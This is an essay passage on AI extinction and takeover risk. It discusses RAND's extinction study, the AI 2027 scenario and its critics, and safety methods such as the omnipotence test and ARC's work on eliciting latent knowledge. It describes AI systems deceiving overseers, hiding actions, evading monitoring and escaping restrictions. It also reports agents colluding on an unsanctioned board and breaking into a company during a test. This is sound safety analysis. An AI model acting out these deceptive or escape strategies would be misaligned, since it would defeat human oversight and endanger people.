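In *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticize Bostrom's approach to existential risk more broadly. They argue that reducing such risks makes sense only when people confront concrete suffering, such as the effects of colonialism, racism and economic oppression. They want new forms of democracy and collective decision-making instead of quick technical fixes imposed by authorities. Their argument suggests that Bostrom gives up too soon on changing the motives of people who would use easy nuclear weapons. He doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature would shrink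 the residual enough, but some of its members want revenge for injustices that a better society might prevent.

Fewer grievances would mean fewer bombers, but halving the number of bombers may not help much, for the reason Bostrom gives. Some people also kill out of delusion or curiosity rather than grievance. On global governance, Schuster and Woods are closer to Bostrom than their criticism suggests. They think peace may require "a kind of planetary government", although they imagine one based on consent and hospitality.

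### The opposite story

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a test for arguments that rest on the mere possibility of a bad outcome. Almost any policy could conceivably lead to disaster, and so could rejecting it, so before acting on one possible disaster we should ask whether an equally possible one supports the opposite policy. Ord and colleagues used similar reasoning about the dropped pencil.

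In an opposite story, every country adopts the freedom tags, and no black ball appears. A small group takes control of the system and orders a vast project to cool the planet. One engineer finds an error in the calculations, as easy to overlook as the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test, and realizes that the project will kill everyone. Her tag records her trying to warn a colleague, and the police arrest her within minutes. No free country remains in which to publish the warning, and nobody can organize a rebellion without the software detecting it. The project goes ahead and humanity dies out.

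This story uses the same kinds of worst-case stipulation as Bostrom's, but here a leak is the only thing that could save anyone, whereas in his story the secret always leaks and cities are destroyed as a result. If the mere possibility of easy nuclear weapons were a reason to build the Panopticon, the mere possibility of the engineer's arrest would be an equally good reason not to, so we couldn't use either story to decide what to do.

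The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that his argument is supported by evidence and doesn't rest on mere possibility. Technology has made mass killing easier, some groups have tried to kill on a large scale, and a large enough population will contain people who would use almost any weapon. A scenario invented only to counter his argument can't offset this evidence.

But there is evidence for the opposite story too. Governments have used surveillance to silence critics, and Bostrom himself notes that effective states have fought the worst wars. What the test shows is that we need to compare the two risks. Let v be the probability that a technology like easy nuclear weapons will devastate civilization if we keep the default condition, and let s be the chance that the Panopticon would prevent this. Let t be the probability of an equally bad disaster that the Panopticon itself adds. Then the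 system reduces the total risk only if

v × s > t.

Suppose v is 10% and s is 50%. The Panopticon then removes 5 percentage points of risk, so it makes us safer only if t is below 5%. If v is only 1%, t must be below 0.5%. Bostrom could answer that t might be negative, because a careful system built in calm times might prevent governments from building a more brutal one in a panic. That is possible, but this third story needs evidence as much as the other two.

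The comparison also changes when narrower measures are available. Suppose screening DNA orders would prevent only a tenth of the disasters counted in v and add no comparable risk of its own. If v is 10%, screening lowers the total risk by 1 percentage point. The Panopticon lowers it further only if t is below 4%, and even then people would have to wear the tags.

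## Extinction scenarios in which every human defence fails

The easy-to-make nuclear weapons in Bostrom's thought experiment would devastate civilization but probably leave survivors. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this.

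To do this, they assumed the AI had a motive to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. Like the collider physicists, they didn't stipulate the disaster itself. They also set a demanding standard, under which neither the collapse of civilization nor any death toll short of everyone counted as extinction.

A single convincing scenario would refute their hypothesis. Confirming it is much harder, because there may always be a scenario that nobody has considered. The team examined nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate as possible causes of extinction.

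### What stood in the way

The table summarises what they found, with climate change divided into two cases because the results were so different.

| Threat | What protects people | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | There are too many people in too many places | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Disease | Remote communities would isolate themselves | Extinction can't be ruled out |
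| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | People could move, even to the poles | Not an extinction threat |
| Warming from far more potent gases | Monitoring might catch the production, but nowhere would stay habitable afterwards | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

For nuclear war, the team assumed that the AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. Even if it chose targets to produce as much smoke as possible, the war would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A much milder winter than the one the meteor caused could still starve billions of people, but the team was asking whether anyone would survive, and thought that some people would and might rebuild.

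The size of the human population makes it harder for a disease to cause extinction. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 is enough, a catastrophe would have to miss fewer than one person in 2 million to cause extinction. Immunity and distance can each save more people than that. If a disease killed everyone it infected but failed to reach one person in 1,000, eight million people would survive even if nobody was immune. Survivors would still need to find one another and have children, so these figures are only a rough guide.

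The team thought that near-total lethality was probably achievable, so they didn't rely on immunity to save humanity. They saw isolation as the main obstacle to extinction, because communities would cut themselves off once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them.

Whether anyone would be immune can also be an empirical question. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of humans, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might have few natural predators. They thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would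 be safe. Unlike the virus story, their warning needed evidence for the missing immunity, and other scientists can dispute that evidence. Much of the debate since then has been about which related research to restrict, because individual mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines and don't reproduce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the technical report behind the warning in its discussion of new destructive technologies.

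Humanity's large population and wide dispersal offer no protection against the potent greenhouse gases, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as calling this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. This result is awkward for a study of AI, because AI might contribute little to the clearest route to extinction.

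The team mostly assessed the threats one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. They also thought that the survivors of one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next. For example, a community that is safe from disease because it is remote may still be vulnerable to famine. So even if each threat would leave survivors on its own, all three together might not.

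### What the AI would still need

Vermeer's team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
- It would have to keep working after the people who maintain it were dead.

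The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four conditions was missing. The conditions are thus meant to be necessary, whereas Allhoff's conditions for permissible torture were meant to be sufficient. An AI with all four might still fail, but if the list is right, removing any one of them would prevent extinction by these routes.

The result applies only if an AI wants to cause extinction, because the scenario assumes that motive. Suppose such an AI has an even chance of gaining control of the physical systems, an even chance of then deceiving people for long enough, and an even chance of then managing without them. It would meet all the conditions one time in eight. The chance of extinction also depends on the probability that an AI ever has this objective. If that probability is 1 in 100, all the conditions are met one time in 800. These figures are invented, and RAND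 didn't estimate the real ones.

The fourth condition creates a timing problem for the AI. The Sociable describes a case in which the AI uses drones to spread a disease. The team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died, leaving the AI unable to pursue the survivors. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, records one speaker's stronger claim that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself without human infrastructure, so if a powerful AI brought down civilization, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

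This is a good argument about an AI that has to hunt down survivors, but it depends on which technology comes first. It also seems weaker for the gases, which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, so the planet would keep heating after the machines stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario doesn't include surviving without human maintainers, although Vermeer's article presents all four conditions as necessary.

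Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives some idea of how far current systems are from meeting the conditions. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control, though Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. To cause a loss of control, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities fall under the second and third of RAND's conditions, and an AI that acquired them would still have to manage without human maintainers.

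The first condition is more controversial. Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would take a sustained effort against people trying to survive. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. It could also come from organisational failure, or from competitors deploying AI too quickly. Part of the disagreement is over which outcomes count, since the paper includes irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of human control, which RAND excluded. An AI could also come to aim at killing everyone without any hostility, if people were in the way of another goal.

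### Losing control before losing lives

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce such risks, rejected RAND's conclusion. One of its objections is that RAND's team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods. The team was trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, an approach the Observatory doesn't find very promising.

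A more specific objection is that conquerors seldom start by killing everyone. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Judging the danger by how many people a single attack would kill therefore sets the standard too high.

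A reader replied that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked about extinction, and that the critics should give an example of a strategy that would work. The first point is fair. The Dutch surrender is evidence about losing control, and extinction would also require a motive and further actions. But the occupiers went on to murder most of the country's Jews, which supports the Observatory's claim that control makes killing much easier. A large, widely dispersed population is hard to wipe out in one attack, but its size and dispersal protect it much less if people already obey an authority that knows where they live and controls their food.

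The demand for an example is harder to assess. If critics may always answer that a superintelligence would think of something better, no study could count against them. A safety engineer designing for unlimited ability can reasonably assume this, but the assumption isn't evidence that a method of killing everyone exists. RAND, however, examined only three methods, so its study can't rule out others.

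### How *AI 2027* ends

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending in which an AI kills everyone. An invented American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. An AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. By mid-2030 the remaining humans are in its way. It releases a dozen diseases that infect almost everyone unnoticed and then kill most of them within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

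All four of RAND's conditions are met by then. The AI aims to eliminate humans because they are an obstacle, it runs the factories, people have trusted it for years, and it has robots to replace them. The ending also rules out the usual ways to survive. Hardly anyone avoids infection, nobody gets a warning, and drones find the people whom distance would have protected. RAND considered reaching isolated communities a major unsolved problem, while *AI 2027* resolves it with drones in half a sentence.

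RAND asks what would have to be true for everyone to die, while *AI 2027* describes a world in which those things are true. The second approach can show how the conditions might fit together and what would result, but the deaths at the end aren't evidence that the conditions will be met. That evidence has to come from the earlier part of the scenario and the research behind it.

The scenario's stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to ask how likely the drones are to find every submarine. By contrast, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents ways in which AI might be involved in killing everyone and deliberately leaves out all the solutions, though it expresses the belief that many potential solutions exist. A reader who noticed only that nobody in its stories is rescued could easily conclude that solutions are scarce.

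### Better technology for both sides

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario acquires godlike powers while everybody else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He points out that the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He sets aside whether AI will advance that fast and asks what would happen if the defenders also had the technology the scenario predicts.

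Some of the defences he has in mind are already under development. Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people whom each case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak grows only if that number is above 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, that telling infected people immediately might cut it threefold, and that a modest improvement in people's immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total reduction is

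4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has an R₀ usually put at 12 to 18, so with these defences in place each case would infect at most about one other person. Buterin offers his numbers as rough illustrations. The defences would also protect people less if one failure, such as a power cut, disabled several of them at once.

Even if these defences worked, they wouldn't save everyone. If each case infects 0.8 others on average, an attack that begins with 1,000 infections leads to about 5,000 in total before it dies out. Those people might all die, but the ending requires the disease to reach almost the whole population. Buterin also expects that constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would detect a quiet outbreak early. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps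 and filters.

He admits that these arguments don't cover mirror-image life or mosquito-sized drones. He thinks that neither could produce such a sudden and complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people might defend themselves against either.

Buterin thinks a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't claim that humans would win. He hopes that a substantial chance of even partial failure would stop the AI from attacking. If the AI already controls 90% of the resources it wants, it would gain the other 10% by attacking successfully but lose everything if the attack failed. An AI that maximises its expected resources should then attack only if it is more than 90% sure of success. Deterrence is weaker if the AI expects to keep most of what it has after a failure, or if it expects humans to take its resources anyway.

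All this depends on three further conditions. Consensus-1 must not control every local police force and defence system, it must not be able to hack all of them at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first could go either way. He is more optimistic about the second than most security experts, because he expects AI that finds software flaws to help developers more than attackers. For the third, he wants everyone to have their own AI, loyal to them, that can warn them about manipulation.

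### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that there was no inconsistency. In his account, the leading companies absorb or defeat their competitors during 2028. Nearly all new technology then comes from OpenBrain's AIs, their Chinese counterparts and the systems derived from them, which share the goal of taking over. These AIs can cure cancer while sabotaging any defence that might stop them later. The second-strongest AI, which Buterin was relying on to install the filters, is one of them. In this ending, nobody works out how to build the loyal AI Buterin recommends until it is too late.

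This reply answers the charge of inconsistency. It also shows that the ending depends less on the diseases than on the earlier assumption that no capable and trustworthy developer remains outside the AIs' control. Under that assumption, prevention, response and resilience all fail for the same reason. Kokotajlo grants that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, but he doubts that such a rival would exist, or that it could keep up if it were six months behind.

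He also concedes that events will probably be messier than the published ending, perhaps involving a war, and says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he thinks humans would lose the war as well. Even if France's power grid could resist hacking, for example, France would still have to defeat an army of robots made in the world's two largest economies. He agrees with Buterin that there would be more room for defences if AI progressed more slowly. That matters for the authors' own forecast, because their median dates for human-level AI were somewhat later than 2027, the single year they thought most likely.

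In the discussion that followed, Tom Davidson questioned whether the AIs could avoid building defences without giving themselves away. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the AI's list left out an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that the AI was hiding something, and the employees could retrain it.

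Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what such an omission means. He thinks a company serious about preventing concentrations of power would be working on better corporate governance, yet hardly anyone treats OpenAI's failure to do more as proof of bad intentions. Consensus-1 could similarly fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would work. Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated the employees' influence. If they all wanted the defences, they would be more like a government and most of civil society pressuring OpenAI than like a few charities doing so. Kokotajlo accepted this, and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few junior staff who were suspicious of it.

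A company whose leaders distrust its AI would be in a different position from OpenBrain. The ending's description of the attack doesn't show this, because by then no one is left to distrust the AI.

Having several powerful AIs might not help, because they could all be untrustworthy and agree to divide the world between them. Davidson suggested that one of them might inform on the others in return for a share of future resources, which humans could promise through their legal institutions. Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that humans would make a large enough offer, even if doing so would save them. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that humans couldn't enforce such a deal against a superintelligence.

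Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about what kind of protection to aim for, which is relevant to Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo prefers armour when it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armour all the time. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. Buterin fears that relying on a single trusted AI would leave people with no defence if it proved untrustworthy.

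Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, showing who builds the defences, when they do it, and how the AIs fail to stop them. The request is useful because a list of possible filters and sensors leaves out most of the difficulties Kokotajlo raised. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, has also published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario about several superhuman AIs. It keeps the timeline fixed because changing too many things at once would muddy the analysis. Someone could test Buterin's objection in the same way, by leaving the rest of *AI 2027* alone and adding one country that refuses to let either company's AIs run its hospitals, police or pathogen detectors.

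## Safety tests that assume an all-powerful AI

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about what a powerful AI could do and how well people could defend themselves. An engineer can avoid that dispute by assuming that the AI can do anything and asking whether it would still be safe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes this test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). An AI passes if it would still do what its designers intended, or at least fail without causing a catastrophe, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. An AI therefore can't pass just because its ignorance or weakness protects people.

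### Safe only because it is weak

Suppose a company builds an AI to answer its customers and instructs it to minimise the number of complaints. The AI can only write replies and offer refunds, so it writes polite replies and offers refunds. If it had unlimited power, it could eliminate complaints entirely by disconnecting the telephones or killing the customers. Its goal would be the same in both cases, and the limited AI is harmless only because it couldn't achieve that goal in the worst ways.

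The company might ask an employee to watch the AI and pause it if it becomes too capable. Yudkowsky gives a similar arrangement as an example of a design that fails, because it works only if the AI can't gain power faster than a person can react. An employee who checks once an hour and needs ten minutes to shut the system down could leave the AI running for 70 minutes after it becomes too capable. The design relies on no AI ever becoming dangerous that quickly, even if perhaps none has so far. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect any new ability that its programmers haven't approved, and pause itself until they do. He also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones. Forbidding the AI to disconnect telephones would still let it kill customers, but permitting only replies and refunds would rule out both.

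Yudkowsky wants programmers to treat destructive behaviour under unlimited power as a bug, though he isn't predicting that an AI will become omnipotent. He compares it to NASA discovering that a fault in a rocket's software would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the software even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century, because the fault shows that the program handles some more general case wrongly.

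His scheme still uses estimates of what an AI can really do, but only for a second line of defence. After designing an AI that doesn't seek unapproved contact with the outside world, engineers might also put its computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They should design each safeguard as if the other will fail, but only the cage has to rely on the AI's powers having realistic limits.

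In the comments on *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, on the website Arbital, one commenter asks whether an AI made of many parts must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. The commenter calls this "pretty ambitious" and doubts that such a large gap would develop unnoticed. The reply is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. Another reader points out that the commenter had argued that the gap was unlikely, not that it would be safe.

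That reply requires a detector that keeps working when the AI is far more capable than the detector. An AI that pauses itself doesn't have to wait for an employee to react, but it must recognise what counts as a new ability. Researchers can't make an AI omnipotent to test this, so they have to reason about whether a design would pass.

### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI do what people intend, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to one of those.

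Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and in some a convincing fake replaces the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations. ARC therefore wants to train an additional part, the "reporter", that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a case in which the training would go wrong. The case must be logically consistent and physically possible, but it counts "regardless of how likely that is". The builder can ask for more details and look for contradictions, much as Dowding allows readers of a fantastic story to do. If the case still meets both conditions, the builder has to propose a different way to train the reporter.

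In the first round, the builder suggests training the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know what happened, hoping it will also answer honestly in harder ones. The breaker supposes that the AI and people each reason with a different Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The AI's might record what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. An honest reporter would translate from the AI's network to the person's. But training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that.

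| What happens | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Imitating reporter: is the diamond there? | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious fake | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give identical answers throughout training, so nothing in the training data favours the honest one.

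The builder now revises the proposal so that a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three flaws at random has a 3% chance of checking the right one, so a reporter that imitates the observer will often give wrong answers and do badly in training.

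The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an ideal observer who checks all 100. This reporter does as well in training as the honest one, but it fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder then suggests using AI assistants to improve human science, and the breaker answers that this might take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did. Christiano and colleagues consider several more proposals but find none sufficient.

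### Reasons for assuming the worst

Christiano and colleagues worry that a safety method might work until AI becomes better than people at important tasks and then fail, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also hope the worst case will be easier to study, because they can test an idea against a simplified example in their heads instead of waiting for experiments. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly says that the only assumption simpler than the worst case is that the problem never comes up.

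Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) argues that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. Shlegeris had only just noticed himself doing this. An AI that intends harm will look for gaps in its supervision. If reviewers block 99 out of 100 ways to get a harmful action past them, the AI will use the one that remains, so they have achieved very little. The process that trains an AI, however, has no such intent. If it is equally likely to produce any of 100 models and only one is dangerous, the risk is 1%. Removing half of the dangerous possibilities in such a process halves the risk.

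The vault example combines both situations. The AI searches for plans that look good, so if any plan would fool the reporter, the AI may well find it. But nobody is searching for a dishonest reporter, so whether training produces one depends on how training usually turns out, and the breaker's case might be rare.

The breaker needs another of Shlegeris's reasons, this one from cryptography, to justify insisting that the rare case be handled anyway. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work in easier conditions.

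Shlegeris also considers where research makes the most difference. If the chance of avoiding disaster rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as research advances, a small amount of progress has an effect proportional to the probability of disaster multiplied by the probability of avoiding it. This product is 0.25 when the probability of disaster is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so the same progress has about 25 times the effect at 50%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for a situation worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it is nearly certain should concentrate on situations better than they expect.

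Unlikely problems can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but he can imagine perhaps 100 scenarios that are about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of happening, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would.

Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that the issue comes down to two questions: when we should believe that things will go badly, and when we should work on the possibility that they will. The cryptographer only needs to answer the second. Someone who claims that training will mostly produce dangerous models is answering the first, and needs evidence about what training produces.

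### Whether the standard is too high

There may be no training method that works in every consistent case. Shlegeris answers that researchers can keep a pessimistic assumption until someone convinces them that it makes the problem impossible. This is sensible for a research project, but it doesn't help a company that has to choose between imperfect methods this year.

The procedure might also reject methods that are good enough for real systems. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Suppose training on easy questions produced an honest reporter 999 times out of 1,000, while another method did so half the time. The breaker could defeat both, so the results of the game alone wouldn't show which was better.

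Christiano and colleagues think even the simplest methods that lose the game could be part of a practical attempt to make AI safe, and they expect to need experiments eventually. They also think it would be odd for a method to work in messy real networks and fail in a simple Bayes net. That seems plausible as a general rule, but a method could succeed because real networks have some regularity that the Bayes net lacks. We can't learn from the game how often that happens, so someone has to study real networks as well.

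### From any possible failure to a measurable one

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center later set itself a goal that it can check, which is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and to do so more efficiently than by running the model on random inputs.

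Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent faults, each of which has a probability of one in a million. All three occur together with probability

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ trials to estimate this. Someone who understood the structure could measure each fault separately in about 3 million trials.

ARC conjectures that every model has an explanation, at most about as large as the model, that would let an algorithm do at least as well as random testing. The algorithm cannot rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. This "matching sampling principle" keeps a worst-case element, because it covers every possible setting of a model's parameters, but the algorithm needs to be accurate only on average over randomly chosen questions about the model.

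The successes so far involve simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly outperform random testing for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Trained networks, which are the ones that might be dangerous, are harder to estimate.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's work, explains why ARC plans to watch a network's training and record each new structure as it appears. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs follow from which inputs. If a trained network were that obscure, examining it after training would be hopeless.

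The account also treats a model differently from the questions that people ask it. Training may have shaped the model to fool its examiners, so they shouldn't assume that its untested behaviour is like its tested behaviour. Ordinary sampling is good enough for the questions, since they aren't shaped to fool anyone. This is close to Shlegeris's distinction, and it limits the pessimistic assumption to the model, where it may be needed.

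Much of the plan is still missing. Nobody has managed to state mathematically how to detect that a model gave a good answer for the wrong reason. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC would have to decide how much computing power to spend on explaining each part of a model's behaviour, and that this "seems extremely hard". According to a later reply, the plan has become much more concrete and no longer seems to need this step.

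When Paul Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, he defended its work in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, leaving nobody able to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. ARC is his preferred backup plan for that case. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce a 20% risk of takeover to 19.6%.

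Christiano admits that even if existing methods don't break down, AI might still take over because developers apply those methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. His figures are guesses, but critics can dispute them, whereas a rule that counts every possible failure equally gives them no figures to dispute.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently with the main aim of learning how the test was scored. The incident shows that safety tests can reasonably assume bad conduct, and that a safety plan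 shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It doesn't show how common such conduct is, or that the agents would have killed anyone if they had been more powerful. Christiano thinks more of the same behaviour in a smarter system would be enough to produce an attempt to take over the US government, but one break-in can't establish that.

### A model in which nobody can die

A breaker can use a very simple model, because one failure is enough to refute the claim that a training method always works. A model meant to reassure people has to include the ways the AI could cause harm. Suppose the company simulates its complaints AI and gives it only two actions, replying and refunding. No customer will die in the simulation, however powerful the AI is, because the simulation doesn't include death. It rules out extinction by stipulation, just as the virus story stipulated that extinction was certain.

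In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain to be informative about the risk of human extinction from AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that almost any goal people could give an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They stipulate an AI that can pursue its goal with unlimited power, and leave open whether anyone could build one.

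Kovarik and colleagues explain their approach with the example of a rocket. Alice has aimed it straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A crude model with a moving Moon might settle their disagreement, but a model in which the Moon stands still can't, however accurate it is in other ways. The researchers take a common argument for the hypothesis and list what a model needs to represent each step.

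| Step in the argument | What the model needs | A model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Human concerns that aren't basic building blocks of the model | One with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | Surroundings that the AI can take apart | A virtual conference venue made of inert objects |
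| Enough disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which only a boat can crash |
| A powerful AI could get round any restriction | At least one way round | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or use a trick its designers hadn't foreseen. A model must allow for at least one of these.

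The modeller must also have tried to represent reality, since a model built only to produce a particular answer is no evidence for it. For a rigorous proof, outstanding experts would have to find the AI's best strategies in the model and show that no others are much better. They can do this for some forms of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model rich enough to be informative may be too complicated for anyone to solve. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods.

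They raise this as a possibility but haven't proved it. It also isn't evidence that the risk is high, because a danger that doesn't exist would be just as hard to see. Their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a model of the rocket's flight that includes the Moon's motion is still useless if it leaves out the Moon's width.

Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might divide the question into independent parts and study each in a simpler model. RAND's team did something like this when it assumed that an AI had a motive and asked only whether the AI could kill everyone. Someone else could study whether the robot can get out of the chalk circle, using a model that wouldn't need to include extinction.
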